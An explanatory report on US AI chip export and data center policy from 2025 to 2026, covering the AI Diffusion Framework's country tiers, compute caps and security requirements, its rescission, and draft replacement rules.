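# US AI export and infrastructure policy since 2025: from the AI Diffusion Framework to promoting American AI abroad

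## How US chip export controls work and what can be asked in return for access

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialized chips, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have the most powerful ones. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system that tied access to security requirements at the data centers where the chips would go. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 and turned to selling American AI abroad. It approved large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, allowed some sales to China in return for payment, and tried to speed up data center construction at home. In November 2026 it tightened the controls again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not buy. By then the administration officially called all AI "Super Intelligence"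 (SI), so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to the chips as "advanced SI semiconductors".

Because the US government can block the sale of chips abroad, it can also set terms for allowing it. Over these two years, US officials asked at various times for guarded data centers, screened customers, investment in the United States and a share of the seller's revenue. Whether they could enforce any of these terms depended on export laws much older than the present AI industry.

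### Why chips, and who licenses them

AI development needs algorithms, data, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that compute is much easier to control than algorithms or know-how, because it is physical and comes through a narrow, specialized supply chain. To show how know-how can spread, she cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model a little more than four months after the American company OpenAI released o1. The two models performed about equally well. Many observers believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's outputs or through informal conversations, neither of which customs checks can stop.

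Crates of servers are harder to smuggle, though smugglers have got advanced chips into China too. The controls also become less effective over time. Egan cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. She responds that the most advanced models keep needing more compute, and quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said his company's problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. She seems right about the most advanced models, but this makes chip controls a way to slow a rival down and a poor way to keep any particular capability from it permanently.

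The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods with military uses and are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. (The International Trade Administration, in the same department, promotes exports.) The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. They can also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's best chips, and BIS has jurisdiction over those chips through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software.

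For years, US export controls did not cover renting chips. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies that needed a license to buy chips could therefore use them without one through remote access, meaning over a network and without ever possessing them.

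### Licenses, exceptions and approved buyers

An export license is government permission for a particular export. According to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a reference site for traders, a seller applying to export AI chips must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract and state the total computing power of the goods, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity ordered. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. BIS can then approve it, refuse it, or approve it with binding conditions.

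When an export requires a license, the seller must apply for one, and the likely answer depends on the review policy published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Case-by-case review falls between the two, with officials weighing the facts of each sale. As an example of what they weigh, BIS's *Part 742* lists the factors for goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons: the reliability of the parties, whether the buyer can store the goods securely, how well the importing country runs its own export controls, and what assurances the buyer or its government has given.

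A change in how license applications are reviewed can matter as much as a change in whether a license is required. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) kept the license requirement for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, but moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for applicants who met a list of conditions.

A license exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a license, as long as the exporter meets the stated terms, which can be demanding. In 2023 BIS created an exception for certain less powerful chips and for chips not designed for data centers. To use it for exports to China, an exporter needed a written purchase order, could not sell to a military user, and had to notify BIS in advance. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to review the notice and could block the shipment, so in practice using the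 exception was similar to applying for a license.

A validated end user is a buyer whom BIS has approved in advance, so that sellers can ship to it without a license each time. BIS opened this older program to data centers in the autumn of 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, a note by a trade law firm, explains that American exporters can supply a data center under one general authorization if it first meets strict physical and cybersecurity requirements. The company that owns the chips applies, even if another firm owns the building or provides the guards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the applicant must name the other firms involved and may have to get written assurances from them. BIS can also take the status away. According to Miller & Chevalier's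 *BIS Export Controls* (2026), BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the program at the end of 2025.

Licensing lets a government bargain for something in return at every sale, but it requires a great deal of paperwork. With validated status, most of the bargaining happens at the start, and officials then depend on inspections, reports and the threat of withdrawing the status.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

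On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. It extended the requirement to Macau in January 2023. The stated aim of these controls was to restrict China's military modernization and surveillance. Within a year, BIS had learned that chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well, and that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17, 2023, changed the chip limits and extended the license requirement to more countries. US export rules place countries in group D:1 for national security concerns, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 if they are under a US arms embargo, as China is. Countries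 in A:5 and A:6 get more favorable treatment. BIS now required a license for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. It also required a license for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operated, a point that Crowell & Moring (2026) stress because exporters later came to doubt it. The rule covered the Gulf states because they were in D:4. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar in that group, and the UAE left it only in July 2026, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) also lists Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman among the affected countries. Gulf buyers therefore needed licenses more than a year before the AI Diffusion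 Framework. Their applications had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer had a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. Applications for China had a presumption of denial.

### Measuring computing power

To decide which chips need a license, and how many a buyer may have, BIS uses a measure it introduced in the 2023 rule, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

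MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Engineers count that as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest result.

Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, performs about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same.

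The 2023 rule put a chip in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP was at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also fell in that class if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to prevent buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many smaller chips.

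Officials can also add up TPP across chips to limit a whole order or data center. One license exception, for small buyers, had a ceiling of 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The Bureau of Industry and Security provided a statement for buyers to certify that they had not already received that much. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remote access rule of November 2026 applies above 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s.

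The measure leaves out memory, which limits how quickly a processor gets the data it needs. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but considerably faster memory. When BIS set the limits for its January 2026 policy on China, it added a separate cap on memory bandwidth to a TPP limit of 21,000. A fixed ceiling also allows more training as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given training task kept halving every eight months, the rate Egan cites, then after two years 1,700 H100s could do work that had once needed 13,600.

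### What the government can ask for

The terms that US officials have attached to AI chips and AI projects, or could attach, fall into three kinds:

- A security condition is meant to stop diversion (the movement of a chip to a user or country for which it was not licensed), theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), intrusion, or use by an adversary. Example: a data center must screen its cloud customers and shut out prohibited ones.
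- A safety condition concerns how a developer tests, controls or releases its AI models. Example: a developer must test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.
- A commercial condition requires a company or country to invest, to buy American content or to pay the government a share of revenue. Example: the 25% fee on H200 sales to China that President Trump announced in December 2025, which the law firm Pillsbury describes.

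Security and safety are different, though easily confused. A data center with excellent guards, locks and customer records can still be used to train a model that nobody has tested. A single deal can also serve more than one purpose. In the H200 sales, the fee raises money, while other terms of the same policy address who will use the chips.

Every condition in the following sections raises the same four questions: who must comply, what must they do, who checks, and what happens after a breach? The answers can differ a lot even within one measure. Under the January 2026 policy, the exporter applies for the license, but the buyer in China has to screen its remote users. An independent laboratory tests every shipment before it leaves the United States, so officials don't have to rely on the exporter's description of the chips. The screening is much harder to verify because it happens inside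 the buyer's business and continues for years after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a list of remote users in China, Russia and six other places, but the list is part of the application, so it is submitted before the chips arrive.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, willful violations of export controls carry criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can revoke licenses and bar a violator from future exports. These penalties are a strong deterrent for American exporters, but a foreign buyer with no assets in the United States mostly risks losing its future supply of chips, which is a serious threat only while it still wants them.

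### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 14, 2025 | President Biden orders agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers | Executive Order 14141 |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Framework | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 23, 2025 | President Trump orders a new AI action plan | Executive Order 14179 |
| April 2025 | The administration restricts exports of certain companies' AI chips | Miller & Chevalier |
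| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces the rescission of the AI Diffusion Framework | Federal Register |
| May 2025 | The United States announces AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Egan |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | America's AI Action Plan |
| July 23, 2025 | President Trump orders an AI export program and faster data center permits | Executive Orders 14320 and 14318 |
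| November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves chip exports to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain | Commerce Department statement |
| December 8, 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to China for a 25% fee | Pillsbury |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS publishes case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 31, 2026 | BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses | Crowell & Moring |
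| July 10, 2026 | BIS gives the UAE government and approved companies license-free access | Federal Register |
| September 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" | Executive Order 14434 |
| November 19, 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Framework | Morrison Foerster |

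## The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025

Until January 2025, an American exporter could ship an H100 to Poland or Brazil without a license, as long as the buyer was not owned by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send the most powerful class of AI chips to any country, and it added a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models. But it loosened these restrictions considerably by exempting allies and small orders and by letting other buyers have more chips if they accepted stricter security.

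BIS issued the rule a week before President Biden left office. It took legal effect on January 13, 2025, before the public had commented, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13 BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Nobody can therefore measure how well it worked, but its requirements for buyers are still the baseline for judging what the next administration kept.

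BIS had designed its earlier controls to keep even small numbers of chips from Chinese military and intelligence services, whereas the framework was meant to control large numbers of chips anywhere in the world. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips running for months, so officials reasoned that controlling the location of large clusters would let them influence who could train such models. A worldwide license requirement would also let BIS attach conditions to every large sale and identify the foreign subsidiaries through which Chinese companies had been buying chips.

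### Three groups of countries

How hard it was to buy chips depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Five were in Asia and the Pacific: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The others were Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. BIS said it chose these allies because their governments had measures to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

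Companies from these places could buy chips for use there under a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The buyer signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to a company from outside the group, use them for purposes that US export rules prohibit, or rent them to an outside company for training a very large model. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP in total, or about 16,000 H100s. A company with an office in an allied country could not use the exception if its parent was based outside the group, which excluded, for example, the French subsidiary of an Indian company.

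For the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and for companies based there, BIS kept the existing presumption of denial.

All remaining countries formed a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at about 120. This varied group included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Commentators soon called the three groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, and most of the rule's provisions concerned Tier 2.

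### Country caps and small orders

A buyer from a middle-group country could apply for an ordinary license. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country from 2025 through 2027 reached a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. It would refuse applications beyond the cap, but could raise the cap by up to 100% for a country whose government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. Chips that failed, or that their owner sold or moved elsewhere, would no longer count toward the cap. BIS planned to track each country's total from the purchase orders in license applications and to publish the figures.

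Small buyers could avoid licensing under an exception called Low Processing Performance, which let one company receive up to 26.9 million TPP each calendar year, the limit of about 1,700 H100s described earlier. The exporter had to sell to the owner without a distributor and send BIS the owner's signed statement within 30 days. The exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

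BIS counted only licensed chips against the country cap, so these small orders could take a country's total imports above it. If 30 unrelated companies in one country had each bought a full year's allowance, they would have had 51,000 H100s between them after one year. The main safeguard against smugglers using this loophole was the buyer's signature, though BIS would also have had the paperwork to compare.

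A third exception, for the supply chain, let private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive chips without a license in order to develop, manufacture or store chips, but not to train AI models. These shipments did not count against the caps either. The companies had to record how many chips entered and left each facility.

### National validated end users

A middle-group company that wanted a large data center could apply to become a national validated end user, a status BIS created by splitting the 2024 data center program in two. Each approval covered one country and came with an allowance that grew every quarter until 2027. BIS set the allowances to keep a company's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind what BIS thought the most advanced models would need.

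| Limit | Applies to | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | One buyer, each calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap | Licensed chips in one middle-group country, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | The same | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
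| National validated end user, end of 2025 | The same | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | The same | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | The same | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Several companies in one country could hold this status at once, and their chips did not count against the country cap. A government that persuaded BIS to validate two of its companies could have had 640,000 H100s in the country by 2027, compared with 50,000 through ordinary licenses. BIS wanted middle-group buyers to use the validated program, where it could impose security requirements, and said the caps would encourage them to do so.

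BIS's guidelines also made national status depend on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States. If either government withdrew, the company could lose its status.

### Universal validated end users and the placement of one million chips

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau under a single approval. They had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new data center, and 60 days before moving chips between countries. They also had to accept limits on where they put their computing power:

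- No more than 25% could be outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- No more than 7% could be in any one middle-group country.
- A company based in the United States could have no more than 50% outside the United States.

An American cloud company with universal status and one million identical chips, counting those of its parent and subsidiaries, must keep at least 50% (500,000) in the United States. It may place up to 25% (250,000) across the middle group of countries, with no more than 7% (70,000) in any one country there. The rest of the 500,000 chips allowed abroad can go to allied countries.

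| Location | Number of chips allowed |
|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 |
| The 18 allied countries together | Up to 500,000, less any chips in the middle group |
| All middle-group countries together | Up to 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | Up to 70,000 |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | None |

The company would need at least four countries to use its full allowance of 250,000 chips in the middle group, because three could hold at most 210,000. If it used the full allowance, it could put another 250,000 chips in allied countries. A French cloud company of the same size would face the 25% and 7% limits but would not have to keep half its chips in France.

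If the chips were H100s, the 70,000 that this American company could place in the UAE, for example, would exceed the standard cap on licensed chips for the whole country. To add 7,000 more there, the company would also have to expand elsewhere, raising its worldwide total from 1 million to 1.1 million.

The 50% limit is hard to explain as a security condition. BIS had already judged Germany and Japan safe enough to receive chips without a license, and chips beyond the limit were no more likely to be stolen there than chips within it. According to *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, the limit was meant to keep the United States the main place for training frontier models. In effect, it required American cloud companies to keep investing at home, which makes it closer to a commercial condition, although BIS regarded technological leadership as a matter of national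 security.

### What a validated data center had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required both kinds of validated end user to follow the same guidelines, set out in 19 numbered paragraphs. BIS could ask for more from a national applicant in a risky location. The paragraphs on physical security, cybersecurity and personnel had a later deadline than the others.

| Area | Main duties | Deadline |
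|---|---|---|
| Physical | Constant guard patrols, or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response; no windows around the servers; protection against tampering and seizure of chips | January 15, 2026 |
| Cyber | FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud systems; logs of use; separate devices for model weights | January 15, 2026 |
| Personnel | Vetting of everyone with access; exclusion of former employees of arms-embargoed governments and militaries; a program to detect insider threats | January 15, 2026 |
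| Supply chain | No dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed countries; a secure record of each shipment; inspection on arrival; verifiable disposal | On validation |
| Ownership | No control or influence from arms-embargoed countries; no ties to their militaries; disclosure of their investments | On validation |
| Use | No very large training runs in middle-group countries or for companies from outside the favored group; no support for censorship or unlawful surveillance | On validation |
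| Reporting | A count of chips at each facility twice a year; notice to BIS of any breach; records for five years | On validation |

To meet the requirements on model weights, a company had to review every connection through which someone could reach the weights and limit the rate of outgoing data to what legitimate uses needed. If even this rate would let someone copy the weights within six months, users could have access only through a narrow interface that the company had thoroughly checked. Copying one terabyte of weights in six months takes a rate of about 63 kilobytes per second, a small fraction of the speed of an ordinary home internet connection.

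National applicants also had to explain how they would prove that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick enough reply shows that the responding machine is close to the server. The application, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, also required a cybersecurity plan, a plan for investigating incidents, and an account of how much computing power each intended use would need.

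An outside assessor accredited under the FedRAMP program had to certify the data centers' baseline security every year. BIS could inspect records and visit sites, but it relied on the company's own reports to monitor most other obligations. To enforce them, it could withdraw the company's validated status and refuse future licenses, which would be a serious penalty for a cloud company with billions of dollars invested in American chips.

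The framework oversaw cloud customers less strictly than data centers. National validated end users had to give BIS a list of their customers, but the guidelines did not require this of universal ones. The guidelines also did not forbid either kind from renting out chips for inference (running a finished model). The ban on training models for outside companies applied only to models that reached the threshold for the control on model weights, so a Chinese company could in principle have rented chips abroad to train a smaller model, provided it had no military, intelligence or other prohibited connection.

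BIS stopped enforcing the rule eight months before the January 2026 deadline, and nobody knows how many data centers would have met it. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still showed the rule's full text as part of the federal code in August 2026.

### The control on model weights

The rule added the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations to the US control list under a new export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091. BIS chose training compute as a rough proxy for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

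The rule illustrates how to count the operations. For a simple network with N weights, running one piece of training data forward takes about 2N operations, and working backward to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

Operations = 6 × N × D

A model with one trillion weights would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data. BIS also tried to stop developers from staying under the threshold by training on another model's output. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it as well.

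Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a license, and BIS would presume denial for recipients outside the favored group. BIS reasoned that stolen weights can never be recovered and, unlike a stolen chip, can be copied without limit. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make weapons.

A license exception covered recipients from the United States and the 18 allies, even for data centers in the middle group, if the data centers met the physical, cyber and personnel standards. An American developer could thus store its best model in a British company's data center in Poland, but storing it with a Polish company required a license that BIS presumed it would deny. The control also applied to models that foreign developers trained outside the United States on chips subject to US export rules. BIS warned American cloud companies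 that training such a model for the local subsidiary of a foreign company could make them accomplices if the weights were then exported illegally.

The country caps alone would not have prevented such training. At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The 1,700 H100s that one buyer could get each year through small orders would need almost five years. BIS said the caps would let middle-group countries develop models short of the frontier. That makes sense only if leading developers were going to move well past 10²⁶ by 2027.

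BIS exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It knew of none above the threshold and judged that for the time being their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal it. As a result, a sufficiently strong open release from any country, including China, could exempt more closed models from the US control. People abroad could still use even the most advanced closed models over the internet, because BIS put no new limits on access through apps and programming interfaces.

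### No safety condition on developers

The rule did not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, report the results, add safeguards or delay releases. The AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models, had a narrow role. Together with the Department of Energy, it could give an opinion on whether a closed model was less capable than the best open one. The purpose was to decide whether the export control applied, and the comparison did not depend on whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

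The guidelines for validated end users state that they do not prevent a developer from deliberately publishing its model weights, and published weights fell outside the control. A developer therefore needed a license to send a dangerous model's weights to a Polish company, but not to publish them.

BIS did argue that spreading AI in stages would improve safety by giving people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread worldwide. Guarding weights against theft would also have kept them from people who would strip out the safeguards. But these were expected effects of security conditions, not obligations a developer could breach, such as a duty to test. The human rights requirements are harder to classify because they set conditions on how a data center's customers used the chips, but they also placed no duty on developers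 to test or restrain a model.

When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it therefore gave up a worldwide set of security conditions and limits on where large clusters could be built. This did not remove any safety testing of AI models, because the rule had not required it.

### The argument over the design

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) received 67 public comments on the rule. Some of the rule's problems were visible in its country list. Poland is a NATO ally and Israel is one of the closest military partners of the United States, yet both had to bargain for chips that Spain could get without a license. BIS stated its two general tests but did not explain each country's results.

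BIS responded to such complaints by saying that the middle group had several ways to get chips: small orders, licenses under the cap, a higher cap in return for government assurances, and validated status. This is a good answer to the charge that the rule cut these countries off, but it does little to satisfy a government that resents having to ask.

The division was especially awkward inside the European Union. Ten of the 27 member states were on the favored list, and Rhodium Group objected that the rule fractured the EU's internal market. A Polish company building a data center in Germany would need a license where a German competitor would not. A German cloud company with universal status would have to count its Polish data centers against its 25% and 7% limits, just as it would count data centers in Indonesia. Defenders of the rule could say that export controls depend on national enforcement,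 but chips could still leave through the EU's weakest customs office because goods move freely between member states. BIS made no special provision for the EU, which seems the hardest part of the design to defend.

Rhodium Group also warned that the caps defied market logic in some cases and could become obsolete as AI developed. The country cap was fixed at 790 million TPP for three years, so it would allow fewer chips as they became more powerful. It allowed 50,000 H100s but would allow only 25,000 chips with twice the TPP. Better algorithms, meanwhile, would let countries do more with the same computing power. The cap could therefore become both too tight for ordinary business and too loose for security.

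The growing demand for inference made the problem worse. OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could do better on hard problems if it used more computing power while answering. A country might therefore need many chips to serve its own hospitals and companies, even if it trained no models. BIS had based the allowances for national validated end users on the size of training clusters. However, those allowances rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, and BIS promised to review the limits for later years annually. It also argued that publishing the figures three years ahead helped companies plan.

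The most consequential dispute was about China. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organization RAND, explains that the rule used compute as strategic leverage over how AI spreads. It was meant to let the United States and its partners keep their lead and manage the security risks while others still got the benefits. That leverage depends on buyers having no alternative supplier. If Huawei could offer a Gulf or Southeast Asian government enough good AI chips without caps, customer lists or American inspectors, the rule's conditions might drive buyers to Huawei.

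Supporters of the controls replied that China would have few chips to export, an argument Rhodium Group set out and then tested. Chinese companies could no longer easily have advanced chips made abroad, so Huawei had to rely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which would struggle to meet demand even at home. Supporters also argued that the rule would tie other countries to American technology before China could build up its capacity.

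Rhodium Group doubted that this would hold for long. It cited a *Financial Times* report that SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its Huawei AI production line from 20% to 40% within a year. Dutch and Japanese companies could still service the machines already installed in Chinese factories, because their governments had not agreed to forbid it. Huawei had also had months to stockpile foreign memory chips before the United States restricted them in December 2024. But the same restriction threatened Huawei's supply once the stockpile ran out, and Nvidia's next generation of chips was about to widen the performance gap.

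A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights. Rhodium Group, like Egan, thought that large clusters still mattered, since leading developers would use DeepSeek's methods to build even bigger models. But it thought the release had made it easier for AI to spread, in a way that chip controls could not reverse. A company in a middle-group country could now download R1 and run it on whatever chips it had. It might still want American chips, but it had less reason to accept a long list of conditions to get them.

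## The May 2025 rescission and the eighteen months without a replacement

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Framework, the Commerce Department announced in a short press release that it was dropping the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised a regulation that would formally rescind the rule, and a replacement, but gave no date for either. The formal rescission came in November 2026. For the eighteen months in between, the rule stayed in the federal code, but BIS did not enforce it.

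The department objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". These objections mostly concern licenses and country groups. The department did not mention the security standards for data centers, which it could have kept while abolishing the groups. Some senators soon asked to keep the "robust security guardrails on overseas data centers" because foreign subsidies were tempting companies to build abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on July 23 that the administration was still working on the replacement.

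### Guidance on Huawei chips, Chinese models and diversion

BIS issued three guidance documents with the press release. None changed the regulations, so none created a new license requirement. They mattered because the regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Once BIS has published its view that a violation is likely, a company that goes ahead anyway will find it hard to claim it didn't know.

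BIS warned companies about using advanced Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service goods covered by US export rules while knowing of a violation connected with them. BIS reasoned that the foreign direct product rule probably brought the Chinese chips under US export rules, because their designers had used American software or the factories had used equipment based on American technology. The designer would then have needed a US license to send its design to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips. BIS concluded that making the chips had probably broken US law unless the companies had obtained those licenses.

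A data center in Brazil could therefore face American penalties for running Ascend chips. BIS advised buyers to confirm with their suppliers that the licenses existed, and exempted only people who obtained a chip to test what it could do. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed called this the first warning of its kind to rest on a presumption of "high probability". Lichtenbaum (2025) stresses in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS had put companies everywhere on notice, not only American ones. Critics had feared that the framework would drive foreign buyers to Huawei. The guidance made that choice riskier, but it replaced none of the framework's security conditions.

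BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. Existing "catch-all" controls can require a license for almost any export if the exporter knows the export will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an arms-embargoed country. BIS explained that these controls could apply to a company that sold chips to a cloud provider, to a provider that used chips it already had for such a purpose, and to Americans who helped with the training.

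The knowledge requirement left a large gap. A cloud provider in Singapore could still train a commercial model for a Chinese company if neither the provider nor its supplier knew of a military or weapons use. Although the press release described the guidance as covering "training and inference", the policy statement covers only training. BIS also warned that, even without a violation, it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that *could* support such uses on behalf of a company from an arms-embargoed country. A listing would restrict the foreign company's access to American goods.

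BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs of smuggling. They include a customer who had never bought advanced chips before the controls of October 2022, a large order for delivery to a home address, a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are not Chinese companies. BIS advised sellers to find out who owned the customer, get a signed statement of how it would use the chips, and look more closely at any data center of 10 megawatts or more. A 10-megawatt site could run roughly 7,000 H100s, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

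Some of the guidance resembled the framework's requirements for validated data centers, but the framework had put these duties on the data center and backed them with outside certification. Under the guidance, the seller did the checking. BIS described site visits and outside audits only as best practice, so exporters could skip them without breaking a rule. Ignoring an obvious warning sign carried more legal risk, because BIS does not accept ignorance as a defense when a company chose not to look.

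### The replacement that BIS wrote and withdrew

In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS said it would rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a "more streamlined" one, which suggested that parts of the original might survive (quoted in the blog Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). On February 26, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations received a BIS final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation".

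A week later the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described a draft they had seen. The conditions depended on the number of chips:

- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give assurances to the United States.
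- An installation of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from US export control officials.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering whether to require the foreign country to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

The draft did not control model weights, but it was broader than the framework in other ways. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. Japan and the United Kingdom, which the Biden administration had exempted from most of its restrictions, would have had to bargain like other countries. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help stop diversion and make the largest clusters more secure. But he thought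 its worldwide scope suggested that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

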